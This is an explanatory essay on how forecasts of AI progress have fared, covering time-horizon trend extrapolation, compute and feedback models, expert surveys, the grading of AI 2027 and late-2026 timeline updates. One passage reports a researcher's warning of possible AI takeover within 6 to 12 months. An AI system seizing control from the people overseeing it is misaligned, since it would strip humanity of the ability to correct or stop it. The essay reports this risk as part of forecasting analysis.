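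## Forecasts of the pace and how they have fared

Forecasters use three main methods to predict when AI will reach milestones: extending a measured trend, modeling the inputs to progress and the feedback between them, and asking experts. All three are very sensitive to their assumptions, and most forecasts made since late 2024 have underestimated the pace of progress.

### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon is a popular trend to extend, because forecasters can state a milestone in the same unit, human working time. In November 2026 the best models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person roughly a working week, or 40 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working year of 2,000 hours is

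log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6

At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes 20 months and ends in the summer of 2028. At the 7-month doubling time METR first reported in March 2025, it takes almost twice as long and ends in early 2030.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
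| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 |

The choice of target horizon matters about as much as the doubling time, and nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of a method they had used themselves, and doubt that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough. The required reliability also matters, since GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 5.5 times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success delays every date in the table by 9 months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one.

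The doublings may also get shorter. In his spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports a common argument that once a model can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks, it should be able to do so over several months. One reader objected that a junior programmer who can finish a major feature alone is still a long way from guiding a million-line project for years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, models would reach the working-year mark after 16 months instead of 20, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

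Todd's estimate also depended on whether progress was accelerating. He expected something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), and an intelligence explosion, in three to four years if existing trends continued, but thought it could take one or two if progress was accelerating.

### Modelling inputs and feedback

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early model of this kind. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, with 2020 methods. Since nobody could calculate this directly, Cotra used biological comparisons. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest was the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra weighted the comparisons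 and projected when cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets would make the training run affordable. The median date was around 2050, which Cotra moved to around 2040 two years later.

The model assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that it had been halving about every eight months. To see how much this input matters, suppose the target is ten orders of magnitude away and chips per dollar, methods and budgets each improve twofold every two and a half years. Reaching the target then takes 28 years. If methods instead improve threefold a year and nothing else changes, it takes 14 years.

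Readers argued about the model's inputs on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One had suspected forecasters of choosing early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but had come to think they were biased toward late dates instead. Such suspicions are very hard to test, and the reader admitted as much about a related theory involving social pressure.

Later models include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), more effective compute produces more capable AI, which speeds up research, which raises effective compute. The model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model for AI 2027 did. A significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

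Three months later, much of the delay was gone. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the model's coding milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Modest changes in assumptions can move a date that far. If nine doublings remain, shortening the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves 13.5 months, and halving the required horizon saves another 4, for a total of 17.5 months.

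By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping, so they subtract 1, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and project that growth forward until the remainder is large enough for an Automated Coder.

This method avoids guessing the necessary time horizon but requires knowing today's uplift. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their productivity by 4, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought 1.6 was closer. A multiplier of 1 means no gain, so the estimated gains are 3 and 0.6, a fivefold difference, or 2.3 doublings. If the gain doubles every six months, the two estimates lead to forecast dates 14 months apart.

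### Asking people

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, the median date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

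Accuracy also depends on who makes the forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

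| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
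| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd's forecasts for both, made in August 2025 on a panel called LEAP, were higher than most people's. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

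Forecasts were furthest off on new mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

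Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one held. He also expected low scores to rise by a fixed number of points rather than double. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%.

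The misses in the table are therefore less independent than they look. Anyone who doubted the faster trend would have been too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. All three also measure work that a program can grade, where reinforcement learning has helped most. Revenue is a more independent test, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

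Some fast forecasts have failed too. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had earlier found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by that August, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. Models passed 8 hours about half a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it is better to expect it in six to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unlikely to come true and says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions to check along the way, would have been better. Nobody has shown that Todd's correction works for forecasts two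 years ahead, but if it does, Anthropic's prediction becomes a range from early 2027 to late 2030.

AI systems can now make forecasts too. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and general models are only about six months behind. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many important questions about AI are conditional, because the answers depend on what governments and companies decide.

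### AI 2027 so far

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. That year was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, not their median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 18%, 2029 15%, and each later year less, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

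Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that by the end of 2025 the quantities in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, which they consider a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their preferred figure to about 75% as well.

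At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff (the period from full coding automation to superintelligence) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counting from April 2025, it would run from roughly August 2027 to October 2028, starting four months earlier and ending about seven months earlier.

The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario may also have underestimated AI's effect on research. METR's estimates for Anthropic, discussed below, would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. That is compatible with a slower average pace since April 2025, because most of the speed-up is recent.

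These grades come largely from the scenario's own authors. Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts and says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted, but that range comes from those authors too.

### Forecasts made in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to move their dates. Their predictions are easy to confuse because they date different events. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

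- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and could automate all white-collar work.

All the forecasters in Kokotajlo's group now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

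They estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
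| Extending staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The forecasts span only a year and a half, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. The most important number is AI's contribution to the pace, which the group puts at 1.7 times, based on METR's report. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's 80% share of the increase would make its contribution 1.24 times at the low end and 2.6 times at the high end. The low figure is close to the 1.2 that Todd calculated in the spring from Greenblatt's estimate of uplift, when the default version of the AI Futures Model put takeoff about two years away.

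Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a contribution of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The group got the February date by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the date later, because many of the remaining histories were speeding up faster than that. A model that gave the new estimate such a low probability may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are probably a better guide, although most of them leave out further speed-up from automation.

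Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, a warning that, unlike Patel's forecast, depends on what AI systems would do with their capabilities as well as on how capable they become.

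OpenAI's prediction is about research results. Pachocki predicts an avalanche of pretraining advances, but according to overfeed.news, he wrote only that it could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He gave no probability, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't come that year. He also expects further abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is easier to check but has no date.

### If compute growth slows

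The strongest reason to expect slower progress is that training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. The leading laboratories already use a large share of the world's AI chips, and the supply of new ones is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

How much this matters depends on how far away the milestone is. Suppose efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, but training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

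| Effective compute needed, compared with today's | Time if training compute grows fivefold a year | Time if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 million times | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |

The slowdown delays the nearer milestone by 7 months and the farther one by 21. The real delays could be longer because some efficiency gains depend on larger training runs.

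The prospect of slower compute growth is therefore a weak argument against a SAR in 2027, but a good reason to expect a long wait if one doesn't arrive soon. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept this, and give late dates a lot of weight because they expect both compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly later. They also think automated research could make up for the slowdown, depending on the returns to research and how well AI researchers can manage with few experiments.

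METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers compute for experiments a likely cause. If he is right, AI caused less of the acceleration than the November forecasts assume, and the faster pace will be harder to maintain once chips run short.

### Capability and its effects

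Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from a SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research, so evidence that research is speeding up also moves its forecast for superintelligence earlier. Mowshowitz likewise expects a SAR to lead quickly to much broader abilities. People who forecast later dates usually reject this link, because an AI that excels at AI research may still need data from law, medicine or management that nobody can collect quickly. METR's report has no evidence on this. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

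In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus less on what AI will be able to do than on what happens afterwards. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and do not dismiss the possibility that it will improve itself. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effect on society more than the speed of progress in capability does. They say many heads of AI companies instead believe that superintelligence will overcome these limits and fit a century of progress into a few years.

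A SAR in 2027 would not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because a laboratory can give a SAR access to its code and chips in a day, while a hospital that wants to use an AI doctor has to deal with regulators, insurers, staff and patients. A few more years of ordinary economic growth would not refute the AI Futures Project's dates for a SAR either. TED-AI is a better test, because an AI that could do all white-collar work but was hardly doing any would be strong evidence for Kapoor and colleagues.

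So far, forecasts that AI would affect the economy slowly have been more accurate than forecasts that its capabilities would grow slowly. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

Forecasters who predicted AI capability well have been less accurate about its effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo published year-by-year predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ that year. Nardo argues that people could predict capability by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that politics has no similar trends to extend.

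Revenue is one effect of AI that does have a trend line. According to Todd's spring essay, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Even at the 2025 rate, the $100 billion of July 2026 would exceed $10 trillion by July 2029, almost a tenth of the world's current output. If human institutions limit the effects of AI as strongly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, revenue growth should slow well before then, even if models keep improving at today's pace.
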